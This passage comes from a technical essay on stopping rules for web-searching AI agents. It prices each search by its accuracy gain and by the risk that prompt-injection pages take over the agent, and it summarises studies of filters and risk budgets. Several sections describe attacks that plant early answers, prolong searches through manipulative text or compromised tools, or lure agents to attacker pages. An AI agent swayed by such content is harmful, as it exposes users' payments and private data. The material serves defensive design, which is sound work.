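| Full permissions | 300 | 1.1% | $110 |
| Full permissions | 30 | 0.11% | $11 |
| Report only | 300 | 1.1% | $0.55 |
| Report only | 30 | 0.11% | $0.06 |

Reading 270 fewer pages saves about $99 per task for an agent with full permissions and about 50 cents for the report-only agent. On a hard question, the extra pages could easily be worth more than 50 cents. The dollar amounts are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the permissions account for most of the cost.

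Isolation also works better than a shorter search against an attacker whose page appears on the first page of search results. A shorter search would probably still return that page, but an agent without payment access couldn't pay the attacker no matter when it read the page. Removing permissions does little to keep false claims out of the agent's report, and a shorter search can help or hurt.

The two remedies can apply at different stages of one task. An agent looking for a hotel could read hundreds of pages, continuing as long as its answer kept improving, with no access to the customer's card. The software would then discard the first agent's context and pass only the hotel's identifier, the dates and a maximum price to a second agent. The second agent would open a known booking site, read only the few pages it needed to make the booking, and ask the customer before paying.

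## Setting a rule for when to stop searching

An agent should search again only if the expected gain from the search exceeds its cost plus the expected loss from the new pages it brings in. Let $V$ be the value of a correct answer, $\Delta a$ the expected rise in the chance of getting one, $c$ the cost of the search, and $m$ the number of new pages it returns. The agent should search again when

$$V\,\Delta a > c + m\,p\,q\,C$$

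As before, $pq$ is the chance that one page causes a takeover, and $C$ is the average harm from a takeover.

The formula accounts for misleading pages through $\Delta a$, which falls when false claims make answers wrong. This works only if the developer measures accuracy in tests that include false pages. A test with only accurate pages will overstate the benefit of further searching.

### A worked example

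Suppose a correct answer is worth $10, and five successive searches raise accuracy by 20, 8, 3, 1 and 0.3 percentage points. Each search costs $0.02 and returns five new pages. If 1 page in 1,000 is hostile and 3% of hostile pages take over the agent, each page has a 3 in 100,000 chance of causing a takeover.

For an agent that can make payments and open private files, a takeover might cost $5,000. The expected loss per search is then 5 × 0.00003 × $5,000 = $0.75, and the full price of a search is $0.77. For an agent that can only write a report, a takeover might cost $50, so the full price is $0.0275.

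| Search | Value of the added accuracy | Net gain if a takeover costs $5,000 | Net gain if a takeover costs $50 | Worth making if a takeover costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $1.23 | $1.97 | $13,200 |
| 2 | $0.80 | $0.03 | $0.77 | $5,200 |
| 3 | $0.30 | −$0.47 | $0.27 | $1,867 |
| 4 | $0.10 | −$0.67 | $0.07 | $533 |
| 5 | $0.03 | −$0.74 | $0.0025 | $67 |

The agent with full permissions should stop after two searches, and the second is barely worth making. The report-only agent should make all five.

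Permissions matter more here than the number of pages read. If the agent with full permissions read one page per search instead of five and learned just as much, the price would fall to $0.17, but the agent should still stop after three searches.

The same calculation gives the penalty to use in training. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, each search should reduce the reward by 0.077 for the full-permission agent and by 0.00275 for the report-only agent. If a developer trains one model for both jobs with a single penalty, the model will search too much or too little in at least one of them.

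On hard questions, long searches can pass the test easily. In OpenRouter's BrowseComp runs, increasing the limit from 1 turn to 25 raised Claude Opus 5's accuracy by 53.2 points, which would be worth $5.32 here. The extra turns cost $0.85 per question and brought in very roughly 100 more results. At the same risk per page, the expected loss from those results is $0.15 for the report-only agent but $15 for the agent with full permissions.

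### Looking more than one search ahead

An agent that weighs only the next search's benefit against its penalty can stop too early if the benefit comes only after several steps. *Learning When to Think* (Salla and Stepputtis, 2026) gives a small example in which stopping after one, two or three steps is worth 0, 0 and 3, and each step carries a penalty of 1. An agent that looks one step ahead stops after the first step because the second adds no value, even though taking two more steps would add 3 for a total penalty of 2.

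The right comparison is between stopping now and the best that the agent could do by continuing:

$$F_d = \max\{W_d,\; F_{d+1} - c\}$$

Here $W_d$ is the value of stopping after step $d$, and $F_d$ is the best value the agent can still reach, after subtracting 1 for each further step. The calculation runs backward from the last step. $F_3$ is 3. $F_2$ is the larger of 0 and 3 − 1, so it is 2. $F_1$ is the larger of 0 and 2 − 1, so it is 1. Continuing after the first step is therefore worth 1, while stopping there is worth 0.

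Many web questions have this structure. To find out whether a supplier delivered on time, an agent may need one search for the supplier's code and a second for the deliveries listed under that code. The code alone doesn't improve the answer, so an agent that looked only one search ahead would never make the first search. But if the delivery records raise accuracy by 40 points, the two searches together bring in $4.00 and cost $1.54, even with full permissions.

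Salla and Stepputtis study networks that refine an internal calculation before acting, so their extra steps bring in no untrusted text. A web agent's extra steps can, so $c$ has to include the expected loss from exposure. Their recursion also assumes that the value at each depth is known. A web agent doesn't know what the next page contains, so it has to use the expected value of $F_{d+1}$.

They also prove two results that help in choosing a rule. If each step adds no more than the one before, looking one step ahead is enough to find the best stopping point. Whatever the pattern of gains, raising the penalty per step never makes the best stopping point later, but it can make it much earlier. In their example, raising the penalty from 1 to 2 moves the best stopping point from the third step straight to the first, because stopping halfway through a two-step search is the worst choice.

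A developer with an accuracy curve can apply the recursion without programming. At each point on the curve, the agent should continue if the gain at any later point, not just the next one, justifies all the searching needed to reach it. A curve averaged over many tasks can hide a late gain, because it may look smooth even if every task has a sudden jump.

### Caps that software enforces

The simplest way to use the rule is to calculate the best number of searches for each type of task and cap searches at that number. A good cap is hard to beat. Salla and Stepputtis trained networks to choose when to stop in twelve tasks, and compared them with networks that always took the same number of steps. The adaptive networks did better than networks using the best fixed number of steps in seven tasks and worse in four.

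A cap treats all searches alike and usually controls the risk of running out of time or money. It lowers exposure only if the agent would otherwise have exceeded it, as Rashidi's tests showed. An agent that reaches the cap without an answer has been exposed to every page it read without any benefit. Nikolić and colleagues gave their agents 120 steps per task. In some tests, they also warned the agents at step 110 that ten steps remained and that they could declare the task unsolvable.

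Writing the cap into the prompt isn't enough. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) examined models that had a budget for tool calls. Most made fewer calls when each call cost more, but they still systematically exceeded the budget. When the prompt only implied the cost, no model kept its tool use under control.

The models were also poor at judging when to call a tool. In one comparison, GPT-5.5 scored 0.72 without a tool and 0.75 when it always used one. When it decided for itself, it called the tool 29% of the time and scored 0.73. With the best possible choices, it would have scored 0.76 while calling the tool only 4% of the time. Identifying those choices requires hindsight, but the comparison suggests that a model's own judgment of when to search is a weak basis for a stopping rule.

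Software can also keep an agent from stopping too soon. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes an outer loop that decides when a research run may end. The loop blocked one attempt to stop because the agent's best candidate had scored so close to the baseline that the difference could be noise. With only an added paragraph in the prompt, the agent had still stopped after one shallow pass. In one of the runs that the loop extended, the extra work didn't change the answer, and on the open web it would have exposed the agent to more untrusted content.

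### Judging whether another search is worth making

A cap stops the agent regardless of what it has found so far. Several published methods instead try to choose the stopping point based on the value of recent searches, the quality of the current answer or a forecast of future progress.

Xiong and colleagues train the model with a controller that scores each recent search by how much new information it brings and how much that information helps the model toward the correct answer. If the score stays below a threshold for several searches in a row, the controller inserts an instruction to stop. If recent searches scored well but the model still assigns too low a probability to the correct answer, the controller prompts it to search once more. The "risk" here is that the context fills with redundant text.

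By the end of training, the agent has to decide when to stop without the controller. Xiong and colleagues tested its decisions by forcing one more search or removing the last one. On HotpotQA, where a question usually requires linking two facts, the agent averaged 2.4 searches and got 40.2% right. Adding a search lowered accuracy to 38.1%, and removing one lowered it to 29.4%. On simpler questions, accuracy was 53.3% when the agent chose when to stop, 51.8% with one more search and 40.1% with one fewer. The agent was therefore stopping at about the right point, although a test of one extra search can't rule out a gain from three. The model was also small and searched a frozen copy of Wikipedia instead of the open web.

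Stopping only after several poor searches in a row protects against quitting one step before a breakthrough. But on the open web with full permissions, three poor searches in the worked example cost $2.31, more than the first and most useful search was worth.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2027), in *Stop or Clarify?*, look at the current answer instead. Their system checks factual claims and calculates a score before each possible search:

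$$\text{score} = \text{risk of stopping} + \text{estimated gain} - \text{cost}$$

The "risk" is that the current verdict is wrong. The system estimates it from signs such as low confidence, thin evidence and conflicts between passages. It estimates the gain from the 20 most similar earlier cases in which it searched again. The cost is 0.10, and the system searches again if the score exceeds 0.56. For example, if the risk is 0.50 and the estimated gain is 0.20, the score is 0.60 (0.50 + 0.20 − 0.10) and the system searches again. If the estimated gain is only 0.10, the score is 0.50 and the system stops.

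The system got 71.3%, 65.4% and 64.0% of claims right on three test sets, 2.1 to 4.6 points better than the best rival on each. The improvement on the smallest set could be due to chance. Removing the cost term hurt results on that set more than any other change to the formula that Dong, Li and colleagues tried.

The results are weaker evidence about when the system stops searching than they first appear. On one set of claims, the system could make at most one extra search and made it every time. On another, it averaged one extra search per claim, and in a run with a higher cap it made exactly one for every claim. The third set, with an average of 0.64, is the only one where the system clearly searched again for some claims and not for others.

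Recent searches and current confidence are both poor guides to when to stop if progress comes in jumps. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (Samanta, Efroni and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA, a system with a model trained to forecast how much improvement the rest of a research project will bring. MIRA makes this forecast before each decision to order another investigation or end the project. The model gives a probability to each of several possible amounts of future improvement, and the forecast is the average of those amounts, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives a 70% chance of no further improvement, 20% of an improvement of 0.1 and 10% of 0.3, the forecast is 0.05.

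This comes closest to the recursion because the forecast covers the whole remaining project. A failed experiment can raise the forecast by ruling out a wrong idea. Training on the system's own progress scores improved its final results in all four research settings, which included symbolic regression and physics discovery but not web search.

MIRA's reward counts only improvements and has no term for risk, so another investigation never lowers the reward, no matter how many resources it uses. To use the method for a web agent, a developer could subtract a penalty for each search that covers the resources used and the expected harm from exposure to untrusted content. The agent would then have a reason to stop as soon as the predicted net reward of another search turned negative.

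Some training environments already deduct a fee when an agent gathers information. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) generates environments from mathematical problems that a computer has already solved. In one type, the agent can inspect options for a fee before picking one, and it receives the value of its pick minus all the fees. "Risk" in this type of environment means spending too much on inspections.

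In one example, the original and the trained agent picked the same option, worth 93.29. The original agent had identified it after two cheap inspections but went on to inspect all 14 options. It paid 134 in fees and finished with −40.71. The trained agent stopped after eight inspections, paid 27 and finished with 66.29.

Shen and colleagues present this pair as an illustration. Across all problems of this type, the average score rose only from 0.310 to 0.376. The agent had trained on other kinds of problem, such as managing stock and planning delivery routes, so the example shows some transfer but not what direct practice could achieve. The agent could also see its fees. A web agent faces no fee for reading a dangerous page, so a developer would have to add a simulated penalty during training.

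### No published rule puts a price on attack

None of these methods makes an agent stop sooner because the next page might be hostile. As of December 2026, no published stopping rule seems to do this. Related methods from agent security limit which pages the model may read or which actions it may take.

*SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to weighing exposure against lost information. It scores each search result for signs of manipulation and hidden instructions, and blocks results above a threshold. It sets the threshold to catch as many hostile pages as possible while wrongly blocking no more than 0.5% of clean results. But this rule judges one page at a time, so the agent still needs another rule to decide whether to search again.

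In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) give an agent one risk budget for a whole task. Before each action, their system samples several possible outcomes and calculates an average that gives the most weight to the worst ones. It then checks whether this average fits within the remaining budget, so a risky early step leaves less room for later ones. This reduced the success rate of attacks that hide instructions in outside content from 45.5% to 14.0% for Llama3-70B and from 23.8% to 17.1% for Qwen2-72B, two older models. The system counts risky actions against the budget instead of pages read, and it doesn't weigh the risk against what the agent might learn.

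*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) treats quitting as a way for an agent to avoid harm. It measures risk by how likely and how severe a tool call's consequences are, so it too is about actions.

The focus on the worst outcomes is useful here too, because the rule at the start of this section uses an average loss. That suits a company that handles millions of tasks, but a person who couldn't absorb a $5,000 loss should use a higher figure for $C$.

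### Estimating the missing numbers

Logs provide $c$ and $m$ directly. $V$ is the difference in value between a right answer and a wrong one, so it includes any harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer brings in $10 and a wrong one costs the user $40, then $V$ is $50, and the agent with full permissions should make a third search.

Small accuracy gains are hard to measure. If the agent is right about half the time, it takes more than 200,000 attempts at each budget to distinguish the fifth search's gain of 0.3 points from chance (at two standard errors). Judging the last three searches together is more practical, because their combined gain of 4.3 points takes about 1,100 attempts at each budget to detect. That gain is worth $0.43, while the searches cost $2.31 for the agent with full permissions and about $0.08 for the report-only agent, so they are clearly worth running only for the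 report-only agent.

The least certain quantity is $pq$, the chance that one page causes a takeover. Multiplying the injection rate in Common Crawl by a success rate of 0.2% gives a chance of 1.6 in 100 million. If 1% of pages on a heavily attacked topic are hostile, and they succeed as often as the stronger attacker did against Opus 5 with probes, the chance is 1.8 in 1,000, more than 100,000 times as high.

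Over that range, the agent with full permissions should make between zero and all five searches, while the report-only agent should make between two and five. Removing permissions therefore also makes the stopping point depend less on numbers that nobody knows well. A limit enforced by software, such as a maximum payment, also helps because it gives the developer a firmer figure for $C$.

Dong and colleagues found that false pages do more damage when they appear late than when they appear early. If that holds, a developer should expect less accuracy from an agent's last search than from earlier ones.

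### How an attacker could game the rule

Anyone who can influence what an agent reads can try to influence when it stops searching. One way is to provide an acceptable answer early, as the false document in *DRNoise* did.

A website can do this just by controlling the order of its results. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests agents on shopping tasks in which the site steers buyers toward particular products. On the hardest set, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 50 runs. In each of them, it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought a product that met the requirements but wasn't the best. Agents often said they had searched enough, in both successful and failed runs.

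Stopping after a few good options is sensible if the first results are a fair sample, and a rule that penalizes exposure to untrusted content makes stopping early more attractive. If the first results might not be a fair sample, the agent could sort the products by price or look at one or two later pages chosen at random, which would be better than reading all 88 pages.

An attacker can also try to keep the agent searching. *LoopTrap* (2026) studies ten kinds of text that distort an agent's judgment of its own progress, including appeals to authority and to the effort already spent. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) describes a compromised search tool that selects evidence to prolong the search. The agent still decides when to stop, but it bases that decision on evidence the attacker has selected.

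Longer searches can also lead the agent to the attacker's own pages. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) put a made-up concept in one of seven items on a list and recorded how often models looked it up. Within each model family, stronger models looked it up more often, and more reasoning effort generally raised the rate. If the attacker has published the only page that explains the term, a careful agent will probably find that page and no honest ones.

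This kind of manipulation is hard to spot in a research agent because, as *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out, it is reasonable for such an agent to look more deeply into a topic.

The best protection is to have software, not the model, handle most of the rule. Software can hold fixed values for $V$, $c$, $p$, $q$ and $C$ and count the new pages, which leaves the expected gain $\Delta a$ as the only quantity that a page can influence. If the developer estimates $\Delta a$ from past runs of the same type of task, no page can change it during a search, but the agent also can't adjust it based on what it finds. A compromise is to let the agent's forecast move the stopping point within a range, say between two and eight searches.

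The lower limit should require an independent check of the main claim as well as a minimum number of searches. The software should reserve a search or two for that check, or an attacker could use up the search budget before the agent gets to it.

Methods that rely on confidence need particular care. In the system that Dong, Li and colleagues built, the estimated risk of stopping falls when the evidence seems plentiful and consistent, and several copies of one false claim could make it seem that way.

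### Making later searches safer instead of stopping

When another search on the open web isn't worth its price, a search limited to safer sites may be. Suppose that after two searches the agent with full permissions can use only a list of trusted sites where the public can't post, and this cuts the risk per page 100-fold. The price of a search then falls from $0.77 to $0.0275. Even if these sites provide only a third of the accuracy gain that the open web would, the third and fourth searches are worth making.

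Starting with the trusted sites is often better still. The agent then has to search the open web only if those sites don't answer the question, and only for the specific fact it still lacks. This works less well when much of the useful information is on forums.

A filter lowers the price of every search. With a standard keyword search and the threshold that Zhou and colleagues chose, a hostile page reached the top ten results in 15.8% of cases, down from 94.1% without the filter. The drop was similar with two other search methods. The filter replaces each page it removes with the next result in the ranking, so the agent still gets ten results, and it hardly changed the quality of rankings that had no hostile pages. If a filter cut the risk by the same 83% in the worked example, the price with full permissions would fall to about $0.15, and the third search would be worth making.

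That is probably optimistic for the open web. Zhou and colleagues used a fixed collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts and attacks that didn't adapt to the filter. On new queries, the filter wrongly blocked 0.59% to 0.65% of clean results, slightly more than intended. In a follow-up, the two small models they tested had no confirmed hijacks even without the filter, so we can't tell from the experiment how many hijacks the filter would prevent.

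### Setting the rule and checking it on logged runs

The number of searches an agent makes is not enough to judge its stopping rule. Ma (2026), in *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User*, works out when a person reading a ranked list should stop if inspecting each item takes a fixed amount of effort. The person may stop after the first item because she always intended to trust it, because it is excellent, or because it is so bad that the rest of the list seems not worth inspecting, and the record is the same in all three cases. An agent that stops after two searches may have found a good answer, accepted a planted one or given up, so the log should also record the answer, whether it was right, and why the agent stopped.

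Ma also shows that a better ranking makes people stop sooner, which leaves less data about the items further down. A stopping rule similarly leaves no data on what later searches would have found, so some runs should continue past the stopping point.

A developer can set and check the rule as follows:

1. Sort past tasks by type, and remove every permission that a type doesn't need.
2. For each type, estimate the value of a correct answer and the cost of a takeover. Use enforced limits on payments and data access to keep the second figure down.
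3. Measure accuracy at three or four search budgets, using a test copy of the search index that includes some false pages. Count the new pages per search.
4. Calculate the price of a search with a low and a high estimate of the risk per page. If the two lead to very different stopping points, reduce the risk with trusted sites, a filter or fewer permissions. If they still differ, use the earlier one.
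5. Choose the budget with the highest value after subtracting the price of all its searches. Enforce it in software, and reserve part of it for an independent check of the answer.
6. Find the point where the rule would have stopped each logged run, and make the agent answer from what it had read by then. Count the right answers lost and the pages avoided, and convert both to dollars.
7. Run the agent again with one search more and one search fewer than the rule allows, then with several more, in case the gain comes late.
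8. Let a small random share of tasks continue well past the rule, with no permission to do anything except write a report. Repeat the calculation when these runs show a change in accuracy, or when the model, the search engine or the known attacks change.
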